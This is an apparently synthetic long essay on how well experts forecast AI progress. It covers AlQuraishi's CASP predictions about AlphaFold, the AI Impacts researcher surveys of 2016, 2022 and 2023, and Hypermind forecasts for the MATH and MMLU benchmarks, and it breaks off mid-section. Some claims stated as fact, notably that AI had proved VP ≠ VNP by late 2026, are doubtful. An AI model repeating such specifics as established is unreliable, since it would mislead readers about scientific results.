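A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. The prediction task is to compute the shape from the sequence.

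### How CASP scores a prediction

Every two years the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not published. Because the shapes are unpublished, teams cannot tune their methods to them. Teams receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to return a predicted shape, which independent assessors then compare with the experimental one (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

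The usual score for a predicted protein structure, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* defines it as the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.) Percentages of 40, 70, 90 and 100 give a score of 75. Random predictions score about 20, a roughly correct overall fold about 50, and an accurate fold about 70. Above 90, the fine details are right too, and any remaining disagreement with the experimental structure may come from errors in the experiment.

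The hardest targets are "free modelling" proteins, which have no known relative to use as a template. Predictors at CASP made almost no progress on them for about ten years before 2012, then improved by using evolutionary data. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across many species, they are probably close together in the folded shape.

### The 2018 forecast

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, at the thirteenth round (CASP13), and its system AlphaFold won clearly on the hardest targets. AlQuraishi (2018), a competitor whose own system had done badly, published a long analysis, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, within days. He estimated that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per round between CASP10 and CASP12. The second-placed group had improved by almost exactly the expected amount, so AlphaFold had added roughly one extra round of progress.

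He wrote that if the new trend continued, the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, by 2022. He would then call the problem of predicting the overall fold solved. He added that there was "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new ideas, and that people may have left the conference "a bit too optimistic", because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

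He had a good argument for caution. Before CASP13, one academic group had learned to predict distances between amino acids but used a simple method to turn them into a shape. Another had a sophisticated folding method but fed it cruder information. AlphaFold in effect combined the two advances. On this account, part of the jump was ordinary progress that arrived early, and he guessed that combining the academic groups' methods might yield another half a round of progress.

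### The 2020 result

At CASP14, DeepMind's new system, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system scored above 90 on 58 of 92 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 points in the assessors' overall ranking, and the next best group got 90.8.

Shortly after the results came out, AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, recalled that two years earlier he had expected a median score between 70 and 90 in 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. He had not written down the late-2020s forecast in 2018. He also remembered expecting a median error of about 4 ångströms by 2022. That doesn't fit very well with the 85 in his 2018 post, since Kryshtafovych and colleagues equate a score of 80 with an error of about 2.5 ångströms.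 He did correct people who credited him with predicting the result, but his written forecast is better evidence than the ones he remembered.

His error also looks smaller when judged by the written forecast, which was about the hardest targets, while 92.4 is the median for all targets. On the hardest, the organisers' trend line for the best CASP14 predictions ended at about 85, so AlphaFold 2 reached in 2020 roughly what he had said might happen by 2022. That makes the written forecast about two years too late, compared with roughly seven to nine years for the remembered forecast of scores above 90.

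He made one more forecast between the two. A few days before he learned the score, he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, and he guessed a median of about 80. He reasoned that DeepMind had again done in two years what he thought would take four, so he brought his 2022 forecast forward by two years. The news was strong evidence, but he assumed a surprise of the same size as the last one, and his guess was still 12 points too low.

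### What the trend line gave

We can roughly reconstruct what different trend lines would have predicted. If the best score on the hardest targets was 60 in 2018 (the organisers say "above 60"), reaching 85 in two rounds would take 12.5 points per round. If AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was also 12.5 points, and this was 1.8 times the old rate, the old rate was about 7 points per round.

| Assumption | Score in 2020 | Year the score reaches 85 |
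|---|---|---|
| The CASP10–12 rate continues and no jump occurs in 2018 | 61 | about 2027 |
| The 2018 jump happens once, then the old rate resumes | 67 | about 2025 |
| Every round repeats the 2018 gain | 73 | 2022 |
| What happened | about 85 | 2020 |

The first row stands in for a forecast from before CASP13, because AlQuraishi's 2018 post doesn't include one. By this measure, his update covered about half of the distance in points (from 61 to 73, when the actual score was 85) and five of the seven years. A different starting score would change the middle column but not the dates. The figures are rough because they mix his averages with the organisers' trend lines.

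In Go, trend lines had predicted progress better than specialists did. In protein structure prediction, the specialist AlQuraishi also extrapolated a trend in his written forecast, using the most aggressive version available. His forecast was still too low because the next gain was about 25 points, twice the gain of 2018. A forecast based on his own warning about a one-off jump would have been even further off.

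He had forecast the academic field fairly well but did not foresee what one team could do in two years. He thought his 4-ångström forecast for 2022 would have been about right for the second-best group at CASP14, and by then public servers roughly matched AlphaFold's 2018 level.

### Why he was wrong

AlQuraishi's own explanation distinguishes scientific problems from engineering problems. In an engineering problem, experts know which pieces they need, and the question is how much work it will take. In a scientific problem, nobody knows the path, so the solution could take a year, a decade or a century. He thought he had "a pretty good handle on the problem", but it turned out to be easier than the field had assumed.

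I think this is right, but it is an argument for a wide range of dates. Someone who believed in 2018 that the path was unknown should have put a noticeable probability on both 2020 and 2040. Uncertainty about the path doesn't explain why the middle of the range was too late.

AlQuraishi says that in 2018 he might have called AlphaFold 2's accuracy impossible without simulating the physics of the molecule. The CASP organisers had made the same assumption. In 2008 they added a contest for refining rough predictions because they expected data-based methods to reach a limit eventually, after which further improvement would have to come from physics. After CASP14 they concluded that this assumption seemed to be wrong and dropped the category from the next round, according to *New prediction categories in CASP15*.

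His 2018 analysis also addressed the wrong system. He had asked how much more the existing approach could deliver, but DeepMind replaced it with one that Jumper and colleagues call "entirely different". The old version condensed the related sequences into statistics, predicted distances from them and then fitted a shape. The new one worked on the sequences directly, repeatedly revised its estimate of which parts were close together, and produced the three-dimensional coordinates itself. People outside DeepMind could not have seen this change in the CASP13 results, but they could have seen that a strong, well-funded team had just arrived and was likely to try new things.

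### How much one forecaster can show

Other dated forecasts from between the two contests are scarce, and no crowd forecast of a CASP14 score seems to survive. The nearest thing on Metaculus is an essay one forecaster wrote after AlphaFold 2, which gives a 50% chance that an Alphabet company would enter CASP15 and a 40% chance that one would win. DeepMind didn't enter, but the forecast was more about a company's plans than about what AI could do.

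So the record comes mostly from one person. It shows that a well-informed specialist who had measured the trend and taken the first surprise seriously could still expect too little progress. It can't show how common this was, partly because anyone who expected the 2020 result but didn't write that down would be missing from it. AlQuraishi gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how unlikely he thought a score of 92 in 2020 was. Without that, his revision could have been an under-update (smaller than the evidence warranted) or a reasonable one followed by an unlikely event.

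### Protein complexes

Most proteins work by attaching to other molecules, so the obvious next step was to predict the shape of complexes, which are several proteins joined together. In December 2020, AlQuraishi predicted that going from single proteins to complexes would be easier than solving single proteins had been. There were about a tenth as many known structures to learn from, but he "wouldn't bet on" this being a serious obstacle. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also expected complexes to be solved next, although CASP14 had shown little progress on them.

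The forecasters were right about the next round, CASP15. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* reports a 31% improvement in the accuracy of predicted complexes. A baseline entry that ran DeepMind's software for complexes unmodified came 31st.

Then progress slowed. At CASP16 in 2024, the best predictions scored around 0.8 out of 1 for identifying which parts of the proteins touch, only a little better than in 2022, and the targets may have been slightly easier (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). More than 30% of the targets were very hard, and each group got only about a quarter of those right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Predictions were worst for antibodies bound to their antigens, likely because the two proteins haven't evolved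 together and so lack the evolutionary signal that the predictions rely on.

It was therefore correct to forecast a big jump for complexes, but a forecast that they would reach experimental accuracy, as single proteins had, would have been wrong at least up to 2024. CASP (2026) describes the CASP16 results as suggesting a "performance plateau" and gave antibodies and similar immune complexes their own category in CASP17. In the first news from the CASP17 conference in Rome, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including for immune complexes, by combining several prediction engines. These rankings don't settle whether the plateau has ended, because a team can come first without being accurate.

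### RNA

RNA, like protein, is a chain molecule that folds, but it is built from different units. The CASP organisers added RNA in 2022, after a survey of the community, hoping that the methods that had worked so well for proteins would carry over. Forty-two predictors, many of them new to RNA and using deep learning, tried twelve targets (*Assessment of three-dimensional RNA structure prediction in CASP15*). The best entries captured the overall folds of the ten targets made of RNA alone, but deep learning did not beat the older methods.

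The result was the same in 2024, when there were 42 targets. Almost every prediction was poor when no related structure was available as a template. The organisers suspect this is mainly because far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are known, which leaves much less data to train on. Some people had apparently over-updated, since CASP (2026) mentions "claims that deep learning methods have solved the problem" of computing RNA and DNA structures and then cites contrary results. The organisers' hope for the new category is weaker evidence of over-updating, because they never published a probability and adding a contest is a sensible way to find out whether the methods work.

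AlQuraishi had suggested a useful rule for where the lesson of AlphaFold 2 should apply. He expected DeepMind to do best on problems with a clear score, a lot of representative data, and machine learning as the main difficulty. He ranked protein complexes first and small drug-like molecules well behind, because the data on those molecules were worse and companies owned much of them. He didn't discuss RNA, but the rule gives the right answer for it.

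He was less successful when the surprise changed his mind about mutations. A month before CASP14, he would have said that AlphaFold 2 would be poor at predicting how a small change in the sequence alters the shape. Afterwards he was "not sure". *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) still lists the effects of mutations among the unsolved problems, so his original view has held up better so far.

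### Drug discovery

Reactions were most divided about drugs. The organisers titled their press release *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) recounts that some people said AlphaFold 2 would transform drug development, while others called this hype. AlQuraishi's answer for the short term was "most likely no". AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins on their own, but chemists need to see them with a drug molecule attached, often to within less than an ångström. He also thought DeepMind would make a serious push on this problem but solve only parts of it.

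CASP16 tested predictions of how drug molecules fit into proteins, using data from two drug companies. DeepMind's next system, AlphaFold 3, placed the molecules with a median error of just over 1 ångström, much better than a traditional program. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think roughly half of its predictions are accurate enough for a working chemist. The proteins were well studied, though, and the public database already contained similar examples. Accuracy falls sharply on unfamiliar proteins. Predictions of how strongly a molecule binds, which matters at least as much, were poor, and giving teams the correct structures didn't improve them.

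That fits "bits and pieces" fairly well up to 2024. In February 2026, however, Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, reported substantial improvements over AlphaFold 3 on drug molecules, antibodies and binding strength, according to Clinical Laboratory International. If those gains carry over to unfamiliar proteins, AlQuraishi's doubts about the structural problem will have held for about five years. His other reason for doubt was that even fast, routine access to every protein's shape would leave the later stages of drug development, where most of the cost falls, as slow and expensive as before.

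## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

AlQuraishi's forecasts are one person's views on one problem. To find out whether a whole field revised its expectations, you have to ask many researchers the same questions before and after a surprise. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, did this in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's first language model to write fluent prose on almost any subject, came out between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

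### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts emailed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two best-known machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), paid participants $50 each.

| Round | People contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 21% |
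| 2022 | About 4,271 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 authors from six venues | 2,778 | 15% |

AI Impacts' blog listed no later round as of October 2025.

Very few people answered both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander counts 45 repeat respondents in 2022, about 6% of that round. Each person saw only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so those 45 people supplied five or six answers per task. Almost every change between rounds is therefore a difference between two groups of people. In 2016, at most about 44 people gave a date for any one task, and AI Impacts split them between two versions of the question.

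One version of the question asked how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions should give the same forecast. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023, people who answered the first version put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while people who answered the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the change between any two rounds of the survey. The rounds are comparable only because AI Impacts kept the same mix of versions each time.

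### Why two near-identical questions differ by decades

AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

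| Event | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations automatable, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations automatable, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 10% or 50%. The result can differ from the median answer. In 2016 the median answer to the date version of the HLMI question was 40 years, or 2056.

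In all three survey rounds, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was 69 to 104 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task. It should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions got different answers, but they list several ways the questions differed. Before answering the occupations question, respondents estimated when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they thought about jobs, or confused what is feasible with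 what employers would adopt.

Asking about specific jobs first is probably the main cause. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answers gave a 50% chance of automating AI researchers within 50 years, the last job within 100 years and all jobs within 90 years. The other group, who had not been asked about specific jobs, gave a 50% chance of automating every task within only 40 years, sooner than the first group expected for AI researchers alone. People who have just named the hardest job they can think of have an obstacle in mind, while people asked about "every task" probably think about the general rate of progress. The instruction about disruption could hardly account for 70 years, unless respondents thought a collapse of science very likely.

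The shape of the averaged curve also widens the gap. In 2022 the occupations curve took 114 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about a third of a percentage point a year, so a group that became 3.5 points more confident would move its date a decade earlier. But the curve's shape explains only part of the disagreement. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 10% for every task and 0.01% for every job.

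A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends pooling the answers to the two questions instead of reporting the HLMI date alone. This is sensible if the questions describe the same event, although the pooled date would then average two answers that can't both be right.

Most respondents probably answered without much prior thought. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Their forecasts for specific tasks are a better test of their judgement, because AI has since done many of those tasks.

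### The 32 tasks

AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In the table, the 2016 and 2022 dates are Alexander's figures for a 50% chance, with half-years rounded up. The probabilities come from the 2016 respondents who were asked for probabilities instead of dates. The last column gives the year AI first did the task, as Alexander judged it in 2023.

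| Task | 2016: even chance by | 2016: chance by 2026 | 2022: even chance by | Done by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 90% | 2024 | no |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from screen video | 2020 | 70% | 2025 | no |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 50% | 2025 | 2021 |
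| Learn to sort lists longer than any in training | 2021 | 50% | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions, with the web, better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | 2027 | 2022 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | 40% | 2027 | no |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2022 | 55% | 2027 | no |
| Provide telephone banking | 2022 | 40% | 2027 | no |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | 2027 | no |
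| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 25% | 2025 | 2023 |
| Recognise an object after seeing it once | 2024 | 25% | 2027 | no |
| Beat the best Go players after only as much practice as they have had | 2025 | 10% | 2032 | no |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning from subtitled films | 2026 | 30% | 2028 | no |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | 2021* |
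| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 65% | 2027 | 2022* |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | no |
| Play a random new computer game at novice level within 10 minutes | 2026 | 25% | 2032 | no |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | no |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 30% | 2032 | no |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 58% | 2027 | no |
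| Write simple Python programs such as quicksort | 2026 | 50% | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions, with the web, better than an expert | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer unsettled questions well | 2026 | 40% | 2032 | 2022 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | 28% | 2029 | no |
| Fake a new Taylor Swift song | 2026 | 60% | 2027 | no |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 30% | 2031 | 2022 |
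| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | 20% | 2027 | no |
| Translate a newly found language from one bilingual document | 2036 | 20% | 2032 | no |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 1% | 2032 | no |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | 2027 | no |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 5% | 2037 | no |

Alexander marks the two starred tasks as done when he scores the 2016 answers but not when he scores the 2022 answers.

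Alexander was at first very impressed by the 2016 group. By his count, they had predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and had got school history essays exactly right. But the essay result depends on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for probabilities gave AI only a 25% chance of being able to write such essays by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2036. If Alexander had used their 50% date, the forecast would have been 13 years too late.

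### Levermore's score for 2016

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared the median answers to the date version with what AI had publicly done within about five and a half years of the survey. He judged that AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19.

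Levermore then altered the forecasts to see whether a faster or slower group would have done better.

| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.19 |
| Every wait divided by 1.2 | 0.21 |
| Every wait divided by 1.5 | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

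(His summary and his main text swap the scores of the two versions that use a factor of 1.5.)

On these figures the respondents had the overall pace about right, although 32 tasks are too few to separate 0.19 from 0.21. The shuffled version instead tests whether they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the dates only once, and the draw seems to have been unlucky. From the counts he gives, the average shuffle would score about 0.27. A forecaster who knew nothing about individual tasks and gave each a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. So the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks improved their score by about 0.03, which isn't much for specialists.

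He says his method is slightly unfair to them. If someone gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, the method assumes they would still say 10% at five and a half years, though a curve through both points would give a higher probability. He thinks this and an opposite bias in the method together raised the score by 5–10%. He also noticed that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

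The respondents' probabilities for 2026, which can now be checked, add up to about 13 completed tasks. Alexander had already marked 11 as done by 2023, so the true total is almost certainly above 13. The respondents were worse at predicting the order in which tasks would be completed than the total. For example, they gave Angry Birds a 90% chance and the Putnam contest 5%.

### The 2022 answers

AI Impacts asked the 2022 group about the same 32 tasks. Alexander found that AI had achieved nine of them, all earlier than the group forecast. It achieved eight of the nine before the date by which the group had given each a 10% chance.

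Alexander's most damaging finding is that respondents gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. An AI program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to happen in 2027. They expected AI to sort images and write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had done both in 2021. AI Impacts had kept these tasks on the list to match the 2016 survey, so respondents may have assumed that the questions meant something harder. To avoid this problem, Alexander looks at five tasks that, in his judges' view, ChatGPT did about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had put them four to ten years away.

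Two of those five judgements look generous, because it is hard to say when a chatbot does the task well enough. The two tasks are explaining a machine's moves in any computer game and giving good answers to unsettled questions, and they produced the largest misses, of nine and ten years. ChatGPT also did the other three tasks, which respondents had expected to be four or five years away. Because one system did all of them, they amount to one large surprise rather than several independent ones.

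The claim that nothing came late means little, because no task on the 2022 list could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023. The earliest forecast date was 2024, for Angry Birds. Any list of forecasts scored a year after it was made will contain only early arrivals, which is the selection problem that Lerch and colleagues describe. The useful measure is the number of early arrivals. If respondents had been right that most of these tasks had less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon, at most about three should have arrived.

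### The three-year slip

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical task moved three years later. Alexander compares this with "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. He thinks researchers name a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. He places them about halfway between always naming the same wait, which would have moved the dates six years later, and keeping to fixed dates, which would not have moved them at all.

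A correct median date can slip by a year for each year without success, so a slip of three years over six is no sign of error. The forecasts also don't seem to follow Platt's Law, the pattern of always predicting success the same number of years away. The most common median answer across the 32 tasks fell from ten years in 2016 (15 tasks) to five years in 2022 (16 tasks).

Grouping the tasks by the wait that respondents gave in 2016 shows where the slip came from.

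| Wait given in 2016 | Number of tasks | Typical change in date by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9 years | 13 | 5 years later |
| 10 years | 15 | 1 year later |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 19 years earlier |

Between the surveys, the predicted dates for near-term tasks moved later by almost the full six years, those for tasks ten years away moved only slightly later, and those for distant tasks moved much earlier. A careful forecaster could have produced this pattern, because a task predicted for 2021 that still looks undone in 2022 must get a later date, while general progress should make the dates for distant tasks earlier. But respondents who answer "five years" for any task that sounds difficult but possible would also produce it, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

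No argument about moving medians can excuse the forecasts for tasks that AI had already done, though. The forecast date for poker moved back eight years between surveys six years apart, even though a machine had won three years before the second survey. The median slip was five years for the nine early tasks and two years for the other 23, so respondents pushed dates back most for tasks that were already done or about to be. Their 2016 dates explain part of this, since five of the nine tasks had been due by 2023. But respondents could only have pushed those dates back if they believed the tasks were still undone. Alexander's finding that researchers had lost track of their own field therefore still holds, as does the weak correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks that AI did, though he was wrong to use the slip as evidence of bad forecasting.

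Grace and colleagues found a similar drift with their own averaging method. Of 18 tasks they compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys and 3 had earlier ones.

### Mathematics moved most

The largest revisions between 2016 and 2022 were in mathematics. The forecast date for AI proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, and the date for matching the best Putnam entrants moved from 2051 to 2027. The date for writing bestselling fiction moved from 2046 to 2032. Each 2016 date was based on answers from only about 20 people, so the sizes of these changes are rough.

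In the January 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years, in 2045, and to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, in 2050. Respondents expected six tasks to take more than ten years, and the Putnam contest was not among them, so its forecast was 2033 or earlier.

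The theorem forecasts of 2037 and 2045 don't show that researchers came to expect a longer wait, because 2037 is the median answer to one version of the question and 2045 is an average over both versions. Among people who got the date version, the typical wait for publishable theorems differed by no more than a tenth of a year between 2022 and 2023, with a margin of error of about seven years either way. The wait for the Putnam contest fell by about three years, which is also within the margin of error. ChatGPT therefore led researchers to expect HLMI much sooner but did not clearly change their forecasts for theorem-proving.

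By late 2026 AI systems had settled several long-open problems, so the 2050 date was about 24 years too late. One of these problems was VP ≠ VNP, open since the 1970s, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the AI-written proofs in a November blog post. The theorems task also requires the system to choose what to prove, and it is less clear that AI does that routinely. If that task counts as done, the 2016 date was 40 years too late, and the 2022 group had corrected 29 of those years. The Putnam revision was better still, moving a forecast of 2051 to within a year or two of the actual date, though the same respondents' poker forecast was eight years too late.

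### The 2019 survey

Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a similar survey in late 2019. They contacted 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. New respondents got a reworded definition of human-level AI, under which machines collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. AI Impacts warns that the changed wording makes much of this survey hard to compare with its own.

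The survey also includes a much better comparison, for which Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 people's answers to the ones they had given three years earlier. A member of the team wrote in the forum thread *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that these people got exactly the questions they had answered in 2016, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the AI Impacts surveys, agreed that their answers are comparable. Since the people and the wording are the same, any difference between the two sets of answers reflects a change of mind.

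The 49 researchers who answered both surveys moved their combined date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2062 to 2076, while several of their dates for nearer tasks became earlier. If they had assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI, the date would have moved by only three years. With so few people, the shift isn't statistically significant and could easily be three years or none, but the result does count against a large shift to earlier dates. AlphaZero, the first AlphaFold and GPT-2 all appeared between the two surveys, and these researchers did not move their combined HLMI date earlier in response.

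### The 13-year shift after ChatGPT

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving by one year over the previous six. Among respondents who were asked for a date, the typical predicted wait was 12.5 years shorter than in 2022, with a 95% range of 7.6 to 17.4 years, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A change in who answered doesn't explain the 13-year change either. The 2023 survey drew on four extra venues, but the HLMI date given by people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from everyone else's by only about three months. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others did. Even if their share of the sample had risen from zero in 2022 to 100% in 2023, this would account for only 11 of the 13 years, and the real change in their share must have been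 far smaller. Time in the field and number of citations made no significant difference. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, against 95% in 2023. The people who gave up in 2022 may have held different views, but those views would have had to be very different to explain the change.

The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of evidence, because ChatGPT provided both. The differences between tasks help a little, since general excitement should have shortened every predicted wait. The wait for a bestselling novel fell by about six years, for good answers to unsettled questions by five, and for transcribing speech by nearly three, while the waits for StarCraft, Lego and laundry hardly changed. Most researchers seem to have revised their forecasts mainly for language tasks, where ChatGPT was relevant evidence. The two exceptions were the full automation of surgeons,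 where the wait fell by almost six years, and a robot that outruns people over 5 km, where it fell by three and a half. ChatGPT is poor evidence about either, although with nearly 40 comparisons one or two would look significant by chance.

The 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast is large mainly because the wait was so long, and it seems less dramatic as a proportion. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation of occupations fell from 142 years to 93. Both fell by a little over a third, as if the average respondent now expected everything to happen about one and a half times as fast. The forecast dates for the 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, but 14 months had passed between the surveys, so the waits shrank by about two years. That is roughly what a one-third cut would take off a five-year wait.

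Publicity most likely made researchers take in evidence that had been available for some time. The researchers surveyed in 2022 were behind on what AI had already done, and GPT-3 was two years old when they answered. If they had been up to date, part of the 13-year shift would have appeared in the 2022 survey, and the move after ChatGPT would have been smaller. On this view, the shift was a late correction, and the timing of news coverage is a poor guide to when the evidence became available.

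The forecasts that can now be checked suggest that the 13-year shift was too small, at least for intellectual work. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve open mathematical problems far later than it did. They also gave AI a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune an open language model unaided by 2028. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were devising and testing their own methods for correcting faults in small open models, and that the best of these methods beat ideas from experienced researchers.

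The HLMI forecasts can't be checked against an outcome yet. The year by which the group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving, 2027, moved by only two years between 2022 and 2023, and will soon pass. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 a different panel of experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The panel gave a later date for an easier target than HLMI, but its question was worded differently, and differences in wording alone have moved these dates by decades.

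## Benchmark tournaments held before and after a surprise

Much of the trouble with the surveys came from wording, since two ways of asking about the same event produced dates decades apart. Wording matters less in questions about a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for scoring AI systems. "What will be the best published score on this test next 30 June?" has a numerical answer that is known within a year. Organisers can also repeat the question every year. When a surprise falls between two rounds, the forecasts made before and after it show how much people changed their predictions, and the next result shows whether they changed them enough.

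### MATH and MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A model has to produce the final answer, which a program checks, so guessing rarely works. The best model they tested scored 6.9%. They also gave 20 problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

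Large models did little better than small ones. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that progress would need new methods. At least one person told the team that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond AI's abilities.

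Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a broader benchmark, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions gathered from exams and study materials in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

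### The 2021 forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote both benchmark papers, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays its forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt chose the benchmarks and dates in advance, so every result counted, whether or not it was surprising. This avoids the selection problem that Lerch and colleagues describe.

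The forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022, and about 21%, 31% and 52% on MATH for the following three years. Steinhardt found the 52% forecast astonishingly high and wrote at the time that a system solving more than half of the problems would impress him.

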